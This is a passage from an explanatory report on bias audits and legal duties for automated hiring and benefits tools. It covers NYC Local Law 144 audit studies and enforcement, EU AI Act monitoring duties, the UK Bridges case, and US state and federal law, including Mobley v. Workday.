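For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

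The study found that 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict the nine low ratios out of 386, but the two figures count different things. If about 2.3% of ratios are low and an audit reports 23 of them, the chance that it includes at least one low ratio is

1 − (377 ÷ 386)²³ ≈ 42%

This check is rough because it assumes that low ratios occur independently, but it shows that most of the apparent disagreement could come from counting audits instead of ratios. All the low ratios in the later study came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

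Gerchick and colleagues consider the audits incomplete mainly because of problems with the data:

- **Test data.** About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually produce similar rates for every group, whatever the real tool does.
- **Pooled data.** Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.
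- **Missing details.** The researchers could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of audits. They could not identify the job in 62%, although the law doesn't require employers to state it.
- **Old data.** Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a matching report for 2024, and some of the new ones appeared to cover the same period as the old. A yearly audit of this kind gives no new information about how the tool treats applicants.

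The formula can also make the wrong group look disadvantaged. HackerRank's plagiarism detector flags suspected cheating, so being "selected" is bad for the applicant. If it flagged 10% of group A and 5% of group B, group A would have a ratio of 1 and group B a ratio of 0.5, although group A would be worse off. Gerchick and colleagues left such tools out of their analysis of impact ratios.

### How much missing data could change the results

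In 83% of audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. The law requires the employer to publish how many there were, but not how many of them the tool selected. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate each group could have:

lowest rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

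Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be in group B, a ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their group. If all 20 belong to group B, its selection rate is 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5% if the tool rejected them all and 65 ÷ 120 = 54% if it selected them all, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the people with missing data can't all belong to every group at once. If they are spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share falls to 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

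The range would be narrower if the employer in the example also disclosed how many of the 20 applicants of unknown group the tool had selected. If it had selected 10, the worst case for group B would be that all 10 rejected applicants belonged to it and none of the selected ones did. Group B's selection rate would then be 45 ÷ 110 = 41% and the ratio 0.82, so the missing data could no longer bring the ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for people whose group is unknown.

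### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit concluded enforcement was "ineffective". According to a summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit.

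The Comptroller's staff also examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one problem, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only potential violations, and one company can account for several of them. The difference is still strong evidence that the department's reviews missed problems that other officials could find.

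The auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, about automated hiring tools. Operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place, according to a guide for employers by Christa N'dure. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers followed the law.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, which RiskTemplate describes as pushing the department to look for violations itself. The department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carried out the similar HireVue audits. It sells bias audits, so it would benefit if employers expected stricter enforcement.

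### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, prices, subscriptions and worker protections. WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now.

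These changes make enforcement more likely, but they don't show that the department has penalised anyone for a missing bias audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

The new commissioner's most useful power may be the subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. With an employer's scoring rules and hiring records, the department could establish how much weight the employer gives a tool's output, which outsiders can't see. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena authority, but Wright and colleagues argue that Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to investigate proactively. How far the department can investigate without a complaint may therefore be disputed.

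### What better enforcement could fix

The law has had some effect despite weak enforcement. It created the first public record of such audits, which made both studies of published reports possible. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that it also led some employers to stop using the tools. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly those employers' recruiters choose, which nobody has measured.

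Some of the law's weaknesses come from its scope and enforcement, and others from the audit it requires:

| Weakness | Would better enforcement fix it? | Further change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether a tool is covered | Partly, if the city can examine how they use it | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Reports are hard to find, and new ones replace old ones | Partly, because employers must already post the latest report clearly | A public register that keeps every report |
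| Pooled data and the median hide gaps | No | Results for each employer and job, at the cut-off actually used |
| The audit leaves out age and disability | No | Wider coverage, with methods suited to each trait |
| A tool or its applicants change after the audit | No | Monitoring between audits |

Whether the law should set a minimum ratio is harder to judge. Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could do so, since an employer can currently publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. But a fixed limit of 0.8 would fail many fair tools when the groups compared are small, and it would give employers another reason to hide results or choose data that produce a better ratio. A safer first step would be to require every employer that uses a scoring tool to register its audit with the city, including the results for its own applicants. A low ratio could then trigger an investigation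 instead of an automatic ban.

If the vendor offers only a pooled audit, an employer can use its records to calculate the results for its own applicants without waiting for the law to change.

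## Legal duties to keep testing and monitoring

New York City requires a particular calculation every year. Most other laws on biased AI do not specify a method, but impose one or more of three duties. An assessment duty requires an organisation to examine a system before selling or using it. A monitoring duty requires the organisation to keep checking the system during use. Liability for results makes the organisation legally responsible for discrimination, whether or not anyone checked for it.

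The employer whose third site began rejecting people with a long break in their work history could have met an assessment duty, because its process treated both groups about equally at release. A monitoring duty would have required it to watch for changes. It could have complied by finding the new rule and withdrawing it promptly, even if some applicants had already lost out. Under liability for results, those applicants could still have a claim, and failing to notice the rule would not help the employer.

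### What providers owe under the EU AI Act

Few laws require as much monitoring as the EU's AI Act. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most tools that select job applicants, assess students, score borrowers or help decide who receives public benefits. The welfare agency's fraud tool would probably be high-risk, because that category covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

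Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. Before release, the provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. After release, it must revisit the risk analysis using data from actual use.

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative and suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A vendor that tested every model on one reference group, as pymetrics did, would need to show that the group resembled each model's intended applicants.

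Article 15 covers feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release. Providers of these systems must remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The article would apply to crime prediction software that updates itself from each day's patrols, but it might not apply to a hiring model that stays fixed until its vendor retrains it once a year. Article 10 partly fills this gap, because when providers check training data for bias, they must take particular care where outputs influence future inputs.

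Article 72 sets out the main monitoring duty, which requires the provider to write a post-market monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission was going to set a compulsory template for the plan. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore fit their plans to their own systems, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare.

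### What deployers owe, and what they must send back

Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions for use. The people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to do so. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also check that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for an employer that needs a year to learn whether the people it hired do well.

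Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The deployer must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms they could suffer, the arrangements for human oversight and the procedure for complaints. It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when the facts change.

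The welfare agency would therefore have to do a rights assessment. An ordinary private employer using a hiring tool would not, but it will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. A deployer that has to do both can reuse the relevant parts of one in the other.

Information from the deployer has to reach the provider in three situations:

- **Routine monitoring.** The deployer informs the provider "where relevant", and the provider analyses what it receives under its Article 72 plan.
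- **A suspected risk.** If the deployer has reason to think that the system is a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use.
- **A serious incident.** The deployer must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

Routine monitoring is the weakest of these channels. The provider of the welfare tool doesn't see the caseworkers' dismissals. If the instructions don't require dismissal rates by group, the agency could follow them and never send the figures that would show the problem. The provider has to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, but this duty doesn't cover caseworkers' habits, because they are not part of the system. The two organisations can solve this by agreeing in their contract on a monthly table of flags, dismissals and final decisions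 for each group.

Information can also be missing on the deployer's side. The Act requires a provider's instructions to describe performance for specific groups where appropriate, which would have told Barcelona Activa more about its vendor's platform. But the agency would have had little to send back to the vendor, because its records of what happened after the shortlist had gaps, as Galdón-Clavell found.

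### When discrimination counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. The definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, covers deaths and damaged infrastructure. It also covers incidents that lead to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify.

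The provider must report once it has established that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement, such as the same unlawful practice harming people in several member states. These limits are easier to apply to a crash than to a statistical gap, because a provider might first see a difference in selection rates, confirm it a week later and get legal advice a month after that. The monitoring plan should specify which of these steps starts the reporting period, and a cautious provider would choose the confirmed gap.

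The definition also leaves out some harm. At the employer's third site, a manager's instruction to recruiters caused the gap. The hiring software had not malfunctioned and may have had nothing to do with the rejections, so the employer might have no incident to report under the Act, even though the applicants would have suffered the same harm as if the software had rejected them.

### When the duties start

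The omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and public benefits, Articles 9, 10, 15, 26 and 27 apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is part of certain regulated products, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they still formally apply from August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and it is hard to see which systems the two articles could bind until those rules apply.

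The Act's high-risk duties generally apply to older systems only after a significant change to their design. For example, a provider that lawfully put a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling new copies of the same model without meeting those duties. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Under this exemption, a private employer could use an old tool for years without any duty under the Act to monitor it, even though fairness drift can happen without any change to the design. It is also unclear whether routine retraining is a significant change to the design, and a vendor that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to argue that it is not.

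An employer can also become a provider without meaning to, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. This changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so the employer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer should therefore read the terms of use first.

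### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The GDPR treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but left out deployers. The European Union replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems. Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, so organisations can rely on it before the high-risk duties begin. Sex and age are not special categories, which makes comparisons by sex or age easier.

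The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse and protects the data, for instance by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
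6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict necessity test, according to National Law Review, and the final text keeps it. The text also states that the extension to deployers creates no obligation to look for bias. A deployer that never checks for bias therefore does not breach Article 4a, though it may breach other laws.

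Two of the conditions, the ban on sharing and the deletion rule, are hard to reconcile with continuous monitoring. Under the ban, a deployer can't send its provider a file with each applicant's ethnicity, so it should calculate the results itself and send totals that identify nobody. The ban may also complicate the use of a trusted third party or an outside auditor. The deletion rule seems designed for bias that is fixed once. An organisation that monitors every month could argue that it is still detecting bias, but no court has yet settled the point, so it should set a retention period and record its reasons.

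### The draft standard on bias

The Act requires providers to look for bias but does not specify how to measure it or how large a gap is acceptable. A technical standard is meant to supply the method. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the provider's system can be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

A joint committee of Europe's standards bodies is developing a standard on bias, prEN 18283, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The German standards body's page on the draft, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), describes its scope as covering bias in data and bias from design choices. This includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification, so these organisations help decide which biases the standard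 covers.

The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) summarises its proposed requirements. The provider would identify groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would choose a metric, justify the choice, and then fix its tolerances before testing. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

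One entry for the hiring tool might cover the risk that it rejects qualified women. The metric would be the true positive rate, because the harm is a missed job, and the tolerance might be a difference of 5 percentage points between women and men. Because a system can't satisfy every metric at once, the draft lets a provider choose this one and accept unequal selection rates if the provider can defend the choice.

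The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider to show that the system is acceptable, so a provider could no longer pass simply by testing too few people. Suppose a provider sets a tolerance of 5 points for selection rates, tests 300 people from each group and measures a gap of 2 points at rates near 40%. An ordinary test would show no significant difference, but the true gap could plausibly be as large as 8.6 points, so the provider has not shown that it is within the tolerance. With 3,000 people per group and the same measured gap, the upper limit falls to about 4.1 points and the system passes.

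The draft requires testing of data and outputs but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. The welfare tool could therefore pass because its flag rates were equal, even though the investigations that followed were not. The reason for the difference is practical, since a provider can't measure outcomes before anyone has used the system and may never see the deployer's records. That is a good argument for making the outcome test a condition of continued use, but a weaker one for leaving it optional.

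### Who checks the provider's answer

Napolitano objects that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A company that builds a hiring, credit, education or welfare tool usually decides for itself whether the tool meets the requirements, and can release it without an outside body's approval. The omnibus confirms that, among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve outside assessors. A provider can also declare that its system is not high-risk, though this is difficult for a tool that profiles individual applicants.

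The people affected have no right to see the bias profile in advance. An applicant can't find out which metric the provider chose, what gap it found or how large a gap it was willing to accept. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, challenges more broadly the feasibility and legitimacy of settling questions of fundamental rights through standards.

Authorities can still inspect a system after release. Under Article 77, as amended, equality bodies can obtain a system's documents through the market surveillance authority, which can demand them from the provider or deployer. If such requests were common, self-assessment could work reasonably well, because providers that expected one would have a reason to justify their tolerances. If authorities wait for complaints, Europe may repeat New York's experience with its audit law.

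Discrimination law also applies separately from the AI Act. Napolitano describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into how Facebook delivered job advertisements that were not targeted by sex. In France, women made up 93% of those who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator both concluded in 2025 that the delivery was discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested. Neither decision has the force of a court judgment, but both came before the Act's high-risk duties applied.

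### A public body's continuing duty in the UK

The Equality Act 2010, which predates the AI Act, requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to live face recognition. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of cameras that compared passers-by with a list of wanted people.

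The court ruled that the force had broken the law because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, either through its own tests or independent verification. The court did not find that the software was in fact biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The court understood the commercial reasons for this, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty, which a public body can't delegate. The force also argued that an officer checked each match before acting. The court replied that people make mistakes too, and that the duty concerns the process a public body follows.

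The force's own records were not enough to show whether the software was biased. A larger share of the alerts for women than for men had been false. But the system deleted the face of anyone it didn't match, so there was no count of how many women and men it had scanned. Without those totals, an analyst can't calculate a false alert rate for either group.

The duty continues while the system is in use, so testing the system only at purchase is not enough. A body that learns of a new bias, a changed threshold or a different population has to consider equality again. For the welfare agency, a dated note with the latest results by group, the options considered and the reasons for the decision would be far better evidence of compliance than a supplier's certificate.

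The equality duty requires "due regard" but does not dictate the decision. UK police chiefs restored a lower match threshold in 2024 although they knew that a higher one reduced bias. A body that weighed the evidence carefully might make such a choice and still satisfy the duty, though it could face a separate discrimination claim.

### Colorado drops its monitoring duties

Colorado came closest to imposing a general monitoring duty in the United States. A law it passed in 2024 required risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Businesses objected, and the state postponed the law. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement later that month (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The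 governor signed a replacement on May 14.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It keeps individuals' rights but drops most of the requirements to look for patterns of bias.

| | 2024 law, repealed before it took effect | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None beyond existing discrimination law |
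| Before use | Impact assessment | Notice to the person |
| During use | Risk management programme, yearly review for discrimination, new assessment each year and after a major change | No duty to measure results |
| If the deployer finds discrimination | Tell the attorney general within 90 days | No such report |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |

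The law keeps part of the old approach. Developers, the law's term for providers, must give deployers instructions for monitoring where applicable and tell them about material updates. But the law does not require deployers to follow those instructions. Human review helps the person who requests it, but it does not replace comparing results across groups.

The law's definition of that review is stricter than most. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The law also covers more tools than New York City's, because it applies whenever an output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. It would cover the résumé scorer that counts for half of an employer's decision.

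The law probably would not cover the welfare agency's tool. It covers decisions about public benefits, but it excludes activities related to technology for preventing fraud.

The law still gives organisations a reason to monitor, because a court in a discrimination case must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. A contract can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination when the tool was used as intended. An employer that logged each group's selection rate after the software's screening and again after the recruiters' review could show which step produced a gap.

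Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 an organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. xAI's challenge could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026).

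### Illinois and California look at results

Illinois House Bill 3773 has regulated employers' use of AI since January 1, 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that an employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also can't use postal codes as a stand-in for a protected trait, and must tell employees when they use AI for covered decisions. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices.

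The law does not require an audit, an impact assessment or monitoring. It relies on *disparate-impact liability*, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. This gives careful employers a strong reason to measure their results, but a careless employer may not discover a disparity until someone brings a claim.

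Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. A single test from three years ago would therefore carry less weight than recent results from the same process. If a test found a gap and the employer ignored it, the test could count against the employer.

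California's privacy regulator now requires businesses above certain sizes to carry out a risk assessment before they use automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. They must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Because the rule requires periodic reassessment rather than continuous monitoring, a gap between groups that grows without any obvious change may not trigger an update.

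Connecticut will follow part of this model from October 2027. Its law requires notices rather than audits, but allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing. For an employer that works in several states, the common element is a dated record of results by job and group and of the response to each problem.

### Federal law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also allows disparate-impact claims. If an applicant identifies a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative with less impact.

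Title VII contains no general duty to monitor. The nearest equivalent is in the 1978 federal guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule. Under these guidelines, employers with more than 100 employees should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for each group that makes up 2% or more of the local labour force. The EEOC has moved to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, and this provision could disappear with them.

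Federal agencies have stopped pursuing most such cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the department objects that the approach allows liability for unequal effects alone and pressures employers to make decisions based on race.

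The opinion did not change Title VII, and private and state claims remain available, though applicants who sue an employer are less likely to have the federal government's help. The opinion is not a court ruling, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green considers it binding only on the EEOC, which asked for it. Other federal agencies usually treat such opinions as authoritative.

This leaves employers unsure whether to keep testing, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. Test results can give an applicant's lawyer evidence, and a clumsy response to them can create a new violation. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores. The Court also accepted that, before giving a test,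 an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair chance.

Stopping all measurement seems riskier, because the gap would still exist and an applicant could calculate it from the employer's records during a lawsuit. It is safer to test early and respond to any gap by changing the procedure for everyone, for example by removing a requirement that doesn't predict performance. Changing scores or discarding results because of race risks the kind of claim that New Haven lost.

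### Mobley v. Workday

A California case may show how far a provider is responsible for its tool's results. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

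In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage. The court accepted his allegation that Workday applied one policy to everyone, which was to use its system to score, sort, rank or screen them.

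Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the district court hearing the case reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. In June 2026 the court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss the claims. The law firm Duane Morris says this was not a final ruling on the merits. The decisions so far do not establish that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

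The case already weakens providers' defence that only the employer makes decisions. If a court can treat a provider as an agent, the provider needs results for each customer and each job, and needs to know how customers use the scores.

### Duties and evidence

The table brings these duties together. The dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties assume a new system on its list of sensitive uses.

| Duty | Who owes it | Timing | Evidence to keep |
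|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and test against set limits (AI Act, Article 9) | Provider | Before release and throughout the system's life, from December 2027 | Dated risk file, metrics, limits and results |
| Check data for bias and control feedback loops (Articles 10 and 15) | Provider | During development and whenever the system learns from new data, from December 2027 | Origin of the data, groups covered, biases found and action taken |
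| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools | Before first use and when the facts change, from December 2027 | The assessment, its updates and the notice to the authority |
| Monitor use and inform the provider (Article 26) | Deployer | Throughout use, from December 2027 | Logs, results by group and messages to the provider |
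| Monitor performance after release (Article 72) | Provider | Throughout the system's life, in practice from December 2027 | Monitoring plan, deployers' data, analysis and repairs |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, which the deployer must inform at once | Within 15 days, or sooner for some incidents | When each organisation learned of the incident, the report and the investigation |
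| Have due regard to equality (Equality Act 2010) | Public bodies in Great Britain | Before a decision and throughout use | Own or independent bias tests, and dated reasons for each decision |
| Give notice, an explanation and human review (Colorado) | Deployer | From January 2027: notice before use, explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision | Notices, software versions and reviews, for three years |
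| Assess risks (California privacy rules) | Businesses above certain sizes | Before use, every three years and within 45 days of a material change | The assessment and a record of changes |
| Answer for discriminatory results (Title VII, Illinois, California and EU equality law) | Employer, and in some cases the provider | From the first affected decision, whether or not anyone monitored | Results by job and group, proof that the procedure relates to the job, and alternatives considered |
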